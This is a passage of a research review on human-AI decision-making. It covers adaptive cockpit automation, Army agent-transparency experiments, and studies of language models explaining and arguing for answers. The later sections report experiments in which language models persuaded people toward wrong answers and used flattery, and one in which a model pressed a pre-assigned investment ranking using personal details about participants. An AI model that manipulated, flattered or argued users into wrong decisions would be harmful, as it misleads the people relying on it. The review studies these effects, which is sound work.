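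These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether participants accepted more recommendations or chose better airports. Brandt and colleagues also recorded behaviour but report it separately. The earlier ground-station experiment gives firmer evidence about behaviour because it includes logs of what pilots checked and where they sent each aircraft. The six-participant comparison mainly shows that professionals liked being able to question and adjust the planner.

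Lachter and colleagues list several remaining problems. Participants didn't always understand a play's goal, voice control worked poorly, and there were too many spoken announcements. The station's ability to suggest alternatives was also limited, which is an important gap in a system meant to negotiate.

### Suggesting a handover or forcing one

An operator can also disagree with automation about who should do a task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared automation that suggested taking over a task with automation that simply took it over.

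Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. They watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. A program estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the workload was too high, the automation could take over a task. It scored about 80%, slightly better than a novice.

With voluntary handover, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the automation took over and returned tasks without the aviator's approval, and the aviator could not overrule it. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change. The researchers call these sessions transparent and those without the panel opaque.

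Voluntary handover had some clear benefits. The simulation froze at intervals so that aviators could answer questions about the situation. When handover was voluntary, their average score for understanding was 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when it was forced. One question was about which tasks had been automated, which is presumably easier for aviators to remember when they made the choice themselves. Scores on the radio task were also much higher with voluntary handover, at 62 and 77 compared with 48 and 41.

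Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover increased trust, based mainly on where aviators looked. While the fuel task was automated, it took up 12–14% of their viewing time with voluntary handover and 18–33% with forced handover. Neither their trust ratings nor the share of time they relied on automation differed significantly. Less watching may reflect more trust, but an aviator who has just handed over a task also has less need to check who is in control of it. Some watching was also sensible, since the automation was far from perfect.

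The report's most surprising conclusion is that the transparent panel increased workload and weakened awareness. The researchers recommend hiding such information during demanding flight and showing it on request. It is plausible that an extra panel would distract a busy pilot, but their averages mostly point the other way:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
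|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Anticipating what would happen next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Higher numbers are better in every row. Only understanding was worse with the panel, and pilots' own workload ratings showed no significant effect. Either the averages or the conclusions drawn from them must contain an error, so the study is poor evidence for hiding information from pilots. Its case for letting them decide when to hand over a task is stronger.

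### What the European regulator asks for

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by their relationship with the human user. Level 1 systems assist people, for example by analysing information or supporting a decision. Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with people and can make decisions or act under human oversight. By these definitions, a planner that only recommends airports is a Level 1 system, even if the operator can negotiate with it.

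The paper calls for "a clear and workable human role", including training, responsibility, alerts, the ability to override the system and a way to recover. It warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. It also says that explanations should suit the situation and its risks, and encourages authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong. These principles would apply to an AI that negotiates with a crew, but the paper sets no separate requirements for negotiation, such as how the AI should respond when a pilot rejects its proposal. EASA gives more detailed guidance on human-AI teaming in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024.

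In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue for comment. It extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. An absent operator can't discuss a diversion during the flight, so she would have to settle her priorities with the system beforehand.

EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

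## Military agents that show their reasoning, confidence or criticism

The experiments on NASA's flight planner could not show whether reasons helped pilots catch its mistakes. Researchers linked to the US Army Research Laboratory could measure this because they fixed in advance how often the agent would be wrong in two simulations, a convoy exercise and a building search. They counted how often people accepted bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. A third study looked at whether a critical tone changed how people saw an agent.

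### The agent's aim, reasons and expectations

Much of the laboratory's work starts from the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around her. It has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, explain how the model matches each level with information from the agent:

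- **Level 1:** what the agent is trying to do, and what is happening around it.
- **Level 2:** why it has chosen that action.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, including its chance of success and how uncertain it is.

For example, an agent that reroutes a convoy could show the new route at Level 1 and a report of a bomb on the old route at Level 2. At Level 3 it could forecast that the detour will add ten minutes. An operator who sees only the new route has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. Wright and colleagues argue that such operators have no reason to take part in the decision and end up "out of the loop".

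The model classifies information but doesn't cover how much of it an operator can use at once. Wright and colleagues expected reasons to help only up to a point, after which more information would overload people and make their decisions worse.

### A convoy with a fallible route planner

Each participant in their experiments took charge of a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. RoboLeader, a software agent that manages the robots, proposed a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard such as a bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic. The participant could accept the detour or keep to the planned route. RoboLeader made six proposals in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong.

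Participants could identify the wrong proposals without RoboLeader's help. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and a commander reported by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If the commander had reported that the planned route was safe, the right choice was to reject the detour. But participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, and a message arrived about every 30 seconds, sometimes meant for another unit.

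Wright and colleagues therefore treat accepting a wrong proposal as a sign of complacency, meaning the operator deferred to the agent instead of using information she already had. But an operator can read every message carefully and still misjudge the situation. The researchers also timed decisions, expecting complacent operators to decide quickly, but a quick decision can equally mean that the answer was obvious.

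Sixty people completed the first experiment, 20 in each of three groups:

- **Notification only:** RoboLeader proposed a detour without saying why.
- **Reason:** it named the hazard, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (an improvised bomb).
- **Reason and report time:** it also said how long ago it had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

| First experiment | Notification only | Reason | Reason and report time |
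|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right proposals accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When RoboLeader gave a reason for its proposals, participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong ones and nearly as many right ones, and they took no longer to decide. The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with the commander's messages. If RoboLeader proposes a detour because of a bomb, and the commander has just reported that the bomb is gone, the conflict is easy to see. Without a reason, the participant has to work out which hazard RoboLeader is responding to.

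### Why the time of a report made things worse

Adding the report time undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues had included it to encourage people to question how good the information was. But a four-hour-old report might be out of date or still accurate, and RoboLeader didn't indicate which. The researchers conclude that the report time made the situation ambiguous, and that unsure participants deferred to the agent.

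Ambiguity explains the result better than overload does. The report time added only a few characters to the message, and participants who saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. Six of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly were in the report-time group, so some people may have known how to use the extra information while others didn't. With 20 people in each group, this could also be chance.

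Participants may have accepted RoboLeader's suggestions when in doubt because their instructions said that each detour was at least as safe as the planned route, and they had no information of their own about the detours. A needless detour would have seemed a minor mistake, while staying on a mined road could be fatal. Some of what the researchers count as complacency may therefore have been sensible caution. But all three groups had the same instructions, so caution alone can't explain why the groups differed.

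The group that received only a reason made the best decisions but gave the lowest trust ratings, though only the difference from the report-time group was significant. Wright and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that participants who had a usable reason examined the proposals more critically. A designer who chose between the three versions by users' trust would probably have picked the one with the report time, which led to more than twice as many wrong acceptances.

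### When operators could see both routes

In the second experiment, with another 60 people, the map now showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, listing every hazard and how much weight the agent had given it.

| Second experiment | Notification only | Reasons | Reasons and report time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
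| Right proposals accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

This time the reasons did not significantly affect any of these measures. Participants who received no reasons already rejected 83% of the wrong proposals, which left little room for improvement. They could also see most of what RoboLeader was reasoning about on their own maps. The report-time group accepted the most wrong proposals, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

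More information did not lead to better decisions overall. Among people who received only a notification, acceptance of wrong proposals was 37 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, but acceptance of right ones was also 24 points lower. Because two-thirds of the proposals were right, the loss on right proposals outweighed the gain on wrong ones, and the total score was slightly lower. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation behind the report, finds that operators with more information rejected more proposals however much reasoning the agent showed. The difference may not be due to the information alone, because weighing hazards on two routes is also a harder task, and participants took several seconds longer over it.

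The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency about automation. They expected high scorers to trust RoboLeader more and to miss more of its errors. In the second experiment, high scorers instead trusted it less and rejected more of its correct proposals, so a designer could not have used the questionnaire to find the operators most likely to defer.

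The wider evidence moderately favours giving reasons. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* concludes that people generally perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals, and that a well-designed display can present those reasons without adding to their workload. It also notes that the effects vary with the task, the kind of agent and how much the agent discloses. The RoboLeader experiments suggest that the effects also depend on how much the operator already knows.

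### A scout that puts its planning model into words

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had a simulated robot generate explanations from the model it used to make decisions, whereas experimenters wrote the table-carrying robot's sentences by hand.

The robot scouts ahead for a human teammate who is searching buildings in a foreign town. It has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen and a microphone that picks up conversations. After scanning a building, it reports whether the building is safe or dangerous, and the teammate decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. If she enters a dangerous building without it, she is killed and the team has to search the whole town again.

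The robot makes decisions by solving a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a mathematical description of a situation in which a decision-maker can't directly observe everything that matters. For example, the robot can't see whether a building is dangerous, so it estimates the probability that it is from sensor readings. Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each part of the model, and the robot fills in the current values.

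| Part of the model | What it contains | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the robot can declare | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| State | Facts about the world, some of them hidden | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transitions | The likely effects of an action | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Observations | What the sensors have reported | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
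| Observation function | How reliable the sensors are | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Rewards | The goals the robot is weighing up | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The confidence figure comes from Bayes' rule, which the table-carrying robot also used to estimate its partner's adaptability. To see how it works, suppose that 30% of buildings contain gunmen. The robot believes that its camera misses gunmen 10% of the time and never reports gunmen who aren't there. Its microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of those without. (These numbers are invented.)

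If the camera shows no gunmen and the microphone hears nothing suspicious, the two possibilities have these weights:

- gunmen present: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006
- no gunmen: 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.63

The robot is therefore 0.63 ÷ 0.636, or about 99%, confident that there are no gunmen. If the camera shows nothing but the microphone picks up suspicious talk, the weights become 0.024 and 0.07, and the robot's confidence drops to about 74%. It may still report that the building is safe, but its teammate can tell from the lower figure that the sensor readings conflict.

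The robot then uses these probabilities to weigh the risk to its teammate against the time she would lose by putting on the gear, and makes whichever declaration has the higher expected reward.

### The camera that missed gunmen

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the robot. One was always right. The other had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe. Each participant completed three missions of eight buildings with one version, which explained itself in one of four ways:

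- **No explanation:** it only reported whether the building was safe or dangerous.
- **Two sensors:** it added what its weapons sensor and camera had found.
- **Three sensors:** it also reported what its microphone had picked up.
- **Confidence:** it gave a percentage and no sensor readings.

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, give an example of the three-sensor message. In a café, the robot detects no weapons of mass destruction and its camera shows no gunmen, but it reports, "My microphone picked up a suspicious conversation." The microphone reading conflicts with the camera's. A cautious teammate puts on her gear, goes in, finds gunmen and learns that the camera missed them. The next time the camera shows nothing but the microphone picks up suspicious talk, she can ignore a report that the building is safe.

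With only two sensors, she would eventually discover that the camera was faulty, but she still wouldn't know when the robot was wrong, because a camera that can't detect gunmen gives the same reading whether or not they are there. Her only safe policy would be to wear the gear in every building that the robot called safe.

The table shows the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
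|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

People made significantly more correct decisions with the three-sensor and confidence messages than with the other two, but how often they followed the robot did not differ significantly. Reporting two sensors was no better than giving no explanation.

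These figures also make it possible to estimate how people treated right and wrong advice. Let *r* be the share of the robot's reports that are right, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong reports that people follow. Because there are only two choices, rejecting a wrong report is always correct. This gives

Followed = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Correct = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − *r*)(1 − 2*b*), which can be solved for *b*. Wang, Pynadath and Hill report in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* that the faulty robot was wrong about one time in six.

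| Faulty robot, estimated | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports followed (*a*) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong reports followed (*b*) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

The two useful explanations reduced both kinds of error. People who received no explanation knew from experience that the robot made mistakes but not which reports were wrong, so they rejected some correct ones. The estimates are approximate because teams that restarted a mission may have faced a different mix of buildings.

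When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference. People followed it 93% of the time when it gave no explanation and 88% of the time when it stated its confidence. The difference could be chance, but stating a confidence such as 78% might also make some people hesitate to follow a correct report.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers added the three-sensor and confidence messages in a second round, after seeing that the two-sensor message had failed, so the groups did not all take part at the same time. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If these were people who found the messages tiresome, the results make explanations look better than they are. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* reports the same results without the two-sensor group, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

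By the third mission of this simulation, Wang and colleagues found that people's trust in the robot correlated more strongly with their share of correct decisions (0.54) than with how often they followed the robot (0.28). The people who trusted it most had ignored one of its mistakes and then followed its next, correct report. They seem to have valued a robot whose errors they could recognise.

### A confidence figure in place of a reason

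In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues ran a later version of the experiment, testing confidence figures on people closer to the intended users, 61 students at a US military college. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. In half of the missions, the robot stated how confident it was.

| | No explanation | Confidence |
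|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Correctly named the faulty part | 41% | 28% |

The same calculation, now with *r* at 80%, suggests that students who received no explanation followed essentially all of the robot's wrong reports and about 86% of its right ones. When the robot stated its confidence, they followed about 35% of the wrong reports and 90% of the right ones. Stating its confidence therefore made students follow the robot less often overall, because they rejected more of its wrong reports, but their trust in it rose.

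Wang and colleagues also describe the students as better calibrated because they followed the robot 78.9% of the time and it was right 80% of the time. Those similar rates alone don't show that students could tell which reports were correct. Someone who followed a random 80% of the reports would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because most of the reports they rejected would be correct. The rise in correct decisions is much better evidence that students were rejecting the incorrect reports.

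A stated percentage also lets people weigh the likely losses from each choice. In this version, students lost three minutes if they entered a dangerous building without gear, and putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds. If a report of safety has a probability *P* of being right, going in without gear loses an average of (1 − *P*) × 180 seconds. Wearing the gear takes 40 seconds whether or not the building is safe. Going without it saves time on average only if *P* is above about 78%, so a student told that a building was safe with 70% confidence should have worn the gear. Students couldn't make this calculation when the robot only called a building safe.

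However, a percentage doesn't show what has gone wrong. When the robot stated its confidence, students felt they understood its decisions better, but fewer could identify the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the figure and stopped thinking about where it came from. Students who received no figure had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot.

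Confidence figures are also useful only if they fall when the agent is wrong. The scout's did, because readings from its working sensors conflicted with those from the broken one. In the invented example above, if the microphone failed along with the camera, the robot would report 99% confidence that a building full of gunmen was safe. A teammate who had learned to rely on the percentage would be more likely to walk in unprotected.

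In some missions, the robot also admitted its mistakes and promised to update its algorithms afterwards. This did not significantly change how often students followed it or decided correctly. The promise was hard to believe because students worked with each robot for only one mission and never saw it improve. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people trusted an agent more when it stated its uncertainty, and in the civilian experiment their trust also fell less after it made an error. Stating uncertainty did not make the agent's apologies more effective.

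### A critical tone

An agent's tone can also affect how much people trust it. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) studied how an agent that helps people plan missions should frame its messages, and whether the framing's effect depends on how much of its workings the agent shows.

Critical framing improved operators' opinion of the agent and their trust in it, regardless of how transparent the agent was. The framing seemed to matter most when the agent showed little of how it worked.

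Criticism may make an agent seem more competent because it suggests that the agent has examined the operator's plan and found a fault. An operator can judge an agent's competence from its reasoning, but when the agent shows very little of it, tone is one of the few clues available. This is only one possible explanation of why tone had more influence when the agent was opaque.

If this effect is real, it is risky. An agent can criticise a good plan as easily as a bad one, and operators would trust a critical agent most when they are least able to check whether its criticism is justified.

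### Messages that separate right advice from wrong

A message can help an operator tell right advice from wrong only if the agent tends to send different messages in the two cases. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

Odds that the advice is right, given the message = odds before the message × (chance of this message if the advice is right ÷ chance of it if the advice is wrong)

The scout with the faulty camera was right five times as often as it was wrong, so the odds before any message were 5 to 1. Suppose, again using invented percentages, that it stated a confidence below 75% in 80% of its errors but in only 10% of its right reports. A confidence below 75% would multiply the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.8, leaving about a 38% chance that the report was right. A confidence of 75% or more would multiply them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, raising that chance to about 96%. The operator should override the low-confidence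 report and usually follow the high-confidence one, even though both come from the same unreliable robot.

If an agent is equally critical when it is right and when it is wrong, the ratio is 1 and the operator can't tell from its tone whether the advice is good. If the tone makes operators agree more often, they will accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. Similarly, the two-sensor message failed because it was the same whether or not there were gunmen inside.

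RoboLeader's reasons worked differently. A warning about a bomb read the same whether the bomb was still there or gone, but the operator could use it to tell which of the commander's messages to check. This also explains why the reasons helped a lot in the first experiment but little in the second, where operators could already see the hazards for themselves.

An experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm supports the distinction between trusting an agent more and judging it better. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* reports that people in the experiment relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and made more correct rejections when their trust came from its transparency.

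The report time that confused RoboLeader's operators could in principle have helped them, since older reports are more likely to be out of date. But to use a report's age, an operator would need to know how quickly that kind of hazard tends to clear. Fog might lift in an hour, while a bomb could remain for days. RoboLeader might have done better to state the chance that the hazard was still there.

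## Language models that argue for their answer

A language model writes its own reasons, whereas RoboLeader and the scout robot could give only the kinds that their designers had prepared. It can answer an operator's objection and, if she still disagrees, restate its case with a new example. It can also argue fluently for a wrong answer, so an operator learns little about whether the answer is right from how well the argument reads.

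An operator may learn from the content of a language model's argument. One view is that argument prompts scrutiny, because a stated reason gives the operator something to check. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake or leave something out, so an operator who examines it should accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Another view is that argument mainly persuades. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, so they may not know enough to find the mistake, and if the model has a ready reply to every objection, they have no grounds for rejecting its answer. They would then accept more right and more wrong advice.

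### More right decisions without better judgment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings, with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Half the participants also read the model's explanations. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

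Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%, which increased the odds of a correct decision (the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones) by about 16%. But the effect of explanations on whether people accepted advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

Both results can hold because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They followed wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%, a difference that could be chance. Weighting each change by how often it applied gives

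Change in accuracy = 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

As in the earlier calculation of team accuracy, accepting more of both correct and incorrect advice helps only if enough of the advice is correct. If most of it had been wrong, the same explanations could have made decisions worse.

The study doesn't rule out a small improvement in judgment. Each person saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the estimate for those listings is imprecise. The data are compatible with explanations lowering the odds of catching an error by 31% or raising them by 20%.

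*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives clearer evidence of persuasion. People who saw only an AI's predictions followed the accurate ones more often than the inaccurate ones. Adding explanations made people follow more predictions overall, but the increase was at least as large for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones, so their decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate. People also took longer to respond when the explanations were persuasive, so they were not simply deferring to save effort.

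### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people learn from an assistant's record, three of which included an assistant that was always wrong. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, described earlier, 61% followed the always-wrong assistant on the last question even though they had seen the correct answer after every conversation.

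The second experiment removed this feedback, and the assistant's record then had no detectable effect on whether students followed it. On the last question, 89% adopted the assistant's answer when it had been wrong four times, and 90% did when it had been right four times.

In the first two experiments, students were unsure about the last question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students received feedback. Instead of each conversation, some students got a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

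| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so being able to argue made the assistant much more persuasive. Students' confidence also moved towards the wrong answer, by an average of 61 points among those who had seen the assistant be right four times and 24 points among those who had seen it be wrong four times. On this scale, 100 points is a swing from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other.

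Students learned from feedback how reliable the assistant was, but they didn't learn to judge individual arguments. The students most often misled were those who had good reason to trust the assistant. Relying on a good record is sensible when errors are rare, but it doesn't protect students from the errors that remain. The record also had a broadly similar effect on students who saw only hints, which suggests they used it much as they would a reliability figure.

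The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and every participant received feedback. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of mistakes. Outside a laboratory, people may see that evidence late or never. Someone who takes career advice may not learn for years whether it was good, and even then can't easily tell how much it mattered.

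Across all four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Models that flattered people in their opening message were more likely to persuade them, even after controlling for how people had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, because the experiments did not randomly assign models to flatter.

### When people can check the argument

The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence that people scrutinize a model's arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements to compare how often models won when arguing for true and for false answers. Among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, the two win rates differed by only about one percentage point. Among those who had been 90% confident, models arguing for the truth won about 17 points more often. The people who resisted false arguments were mainly those who were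 confident and right, presumably because they knew enough to notice the flaws.

Some false answers are also hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. Models told to argue for day five conceded in 54% of their conversations, compared with 4% of conversations overall.

Scrutinizing an answer can also help with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, because the text usually contains everything needed to judge the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's answers to such questions.

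| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, so people were not simply accepting more answers. Based on the figures, the AI appears to have been right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations did better than if they had always accepted its answers. The two studies may disagree because LSAT explanations are easier to check, though the studies also differed in other ways. A reader can compare each step of an LSAT explanation with the question, while a used-car buyer who reads that the mileage is high for the price still needs to know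 what such cars sell for. Even on the LSAT, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

A system can also show people the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess a fact-checking system. Each person saw eight claims, with the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

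One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system labeled this false, with 31% certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which quoted evidence that a turbine on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A second group read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered the system's certainty. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

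| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Evidence documents opened | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The kind of explanation didn't significantly affect whether people used the verdicts, but people who had no explanation opened more of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence made up for the lack of an explanation. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Choosing more research is also easier than overriding a verdict, because participants who chose it didn't have to defend a different answer.

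The certainty percentage influenced people, who used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that both kinds of verdict were equally likely to be wrong, so the percentage couldn't help people judge which verdicts to use. The scout robot's confidence figures helped its teammates only because they fell when it made mistakes.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues that separates the effects of explanations and sources more directly. Explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so a fuller first answer may leave fewer chances to discover an error.

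### Two advisers that agree or disagree

An operator who can't check an argument might ask another AI for a second opinion. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

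In one round, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly answered nitrogen. One AI proposed carbon with 93% confidence, while the other proposed nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two AI advisers' answers would have made them right 78% of the time, so the teams did more than pick between the advisers. They switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both advisers gave it, but 45% of the time when only one did.

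Agreement harmed teams' decisions most when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other AI was right. Teams then rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their right answer more than 10% of the time. Gor and colleagues report much lower overall rates of 3.9% for underreliance and 1.7% for overreliance. These overall rates are hard to reconcile with the switching rates, so the differences between situations are more informative than the totals.

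The explanations seem to have mattered less. When teams revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases and an explanation in only 4%. They tended to choose explanations that quoted the question or closely resembled its wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. But teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they had explanations that cited specific clues. These are observations from real games, not randomised comparisons, so the explanations with clues may simply have come with easier questions.

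With practice, teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, and the share of cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Like the students who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' study, they could see when their advisers were right or wrong.

Agreement between advisers is good evidence only if they don't make the same errors. The used-car researchers tested this by asking GPT-5.1 for separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. They chose the listings so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed still raised their acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80%, and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them that the assessments disagreed changed almost nothing. This supports the case for persuasion,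 since people treated agreement between two outputs of one model as confirmation, even though it didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

### Changed decisions, unchanged opinions

A survey might reveal a persuasive argument's influence if the argument made people think more highly of the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured opinions and decisions separately and found that one could change without the other.

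They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but had no names attached, and a reasonable person could have defended any order. Participants then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the experimenters had assigned in advance. It always followed the same six steps:

1. Give the full ranking and ask why the participant preferred their own first choice.
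2. Support the top company with figures.
3. Concede a strength of the second company, then defend the first.
4. Make the same kind of comparison between the second and third companies.
5. Restate the ranking in terms of finances, growth and risk.
6. Summarise it with one reason for each company.

For half of the participants, the model tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values, while using the same evidence and defending its assigned ranking. Participants who received these personalised arguments moved further towards the model's ranking, and 59.2% of them changed their rankings, compared with 35.0% of the other participants. Matching the model's conversational style to people's personalities had no reliable effect.

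Personalised arguments did not detectably change seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, its trustworthiness and whether its ranking was right. Participants noticed the AI's influence, rating it 5.2 out of 7 on average with personalised arguments and 4.5 without, but noticing it evidently didn't stop it from working. People who disagreed most with the model at the start moved furthest towards it, although they were less inclined to think its ranking was right.

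This strongly suggests that argument can persuade people without better evidence, because the facts and the recommendation stayed the same. It doesn't show overreliance, since no ranking was wrong. Personalisation affected the rankings but made no detectable difference to participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company.

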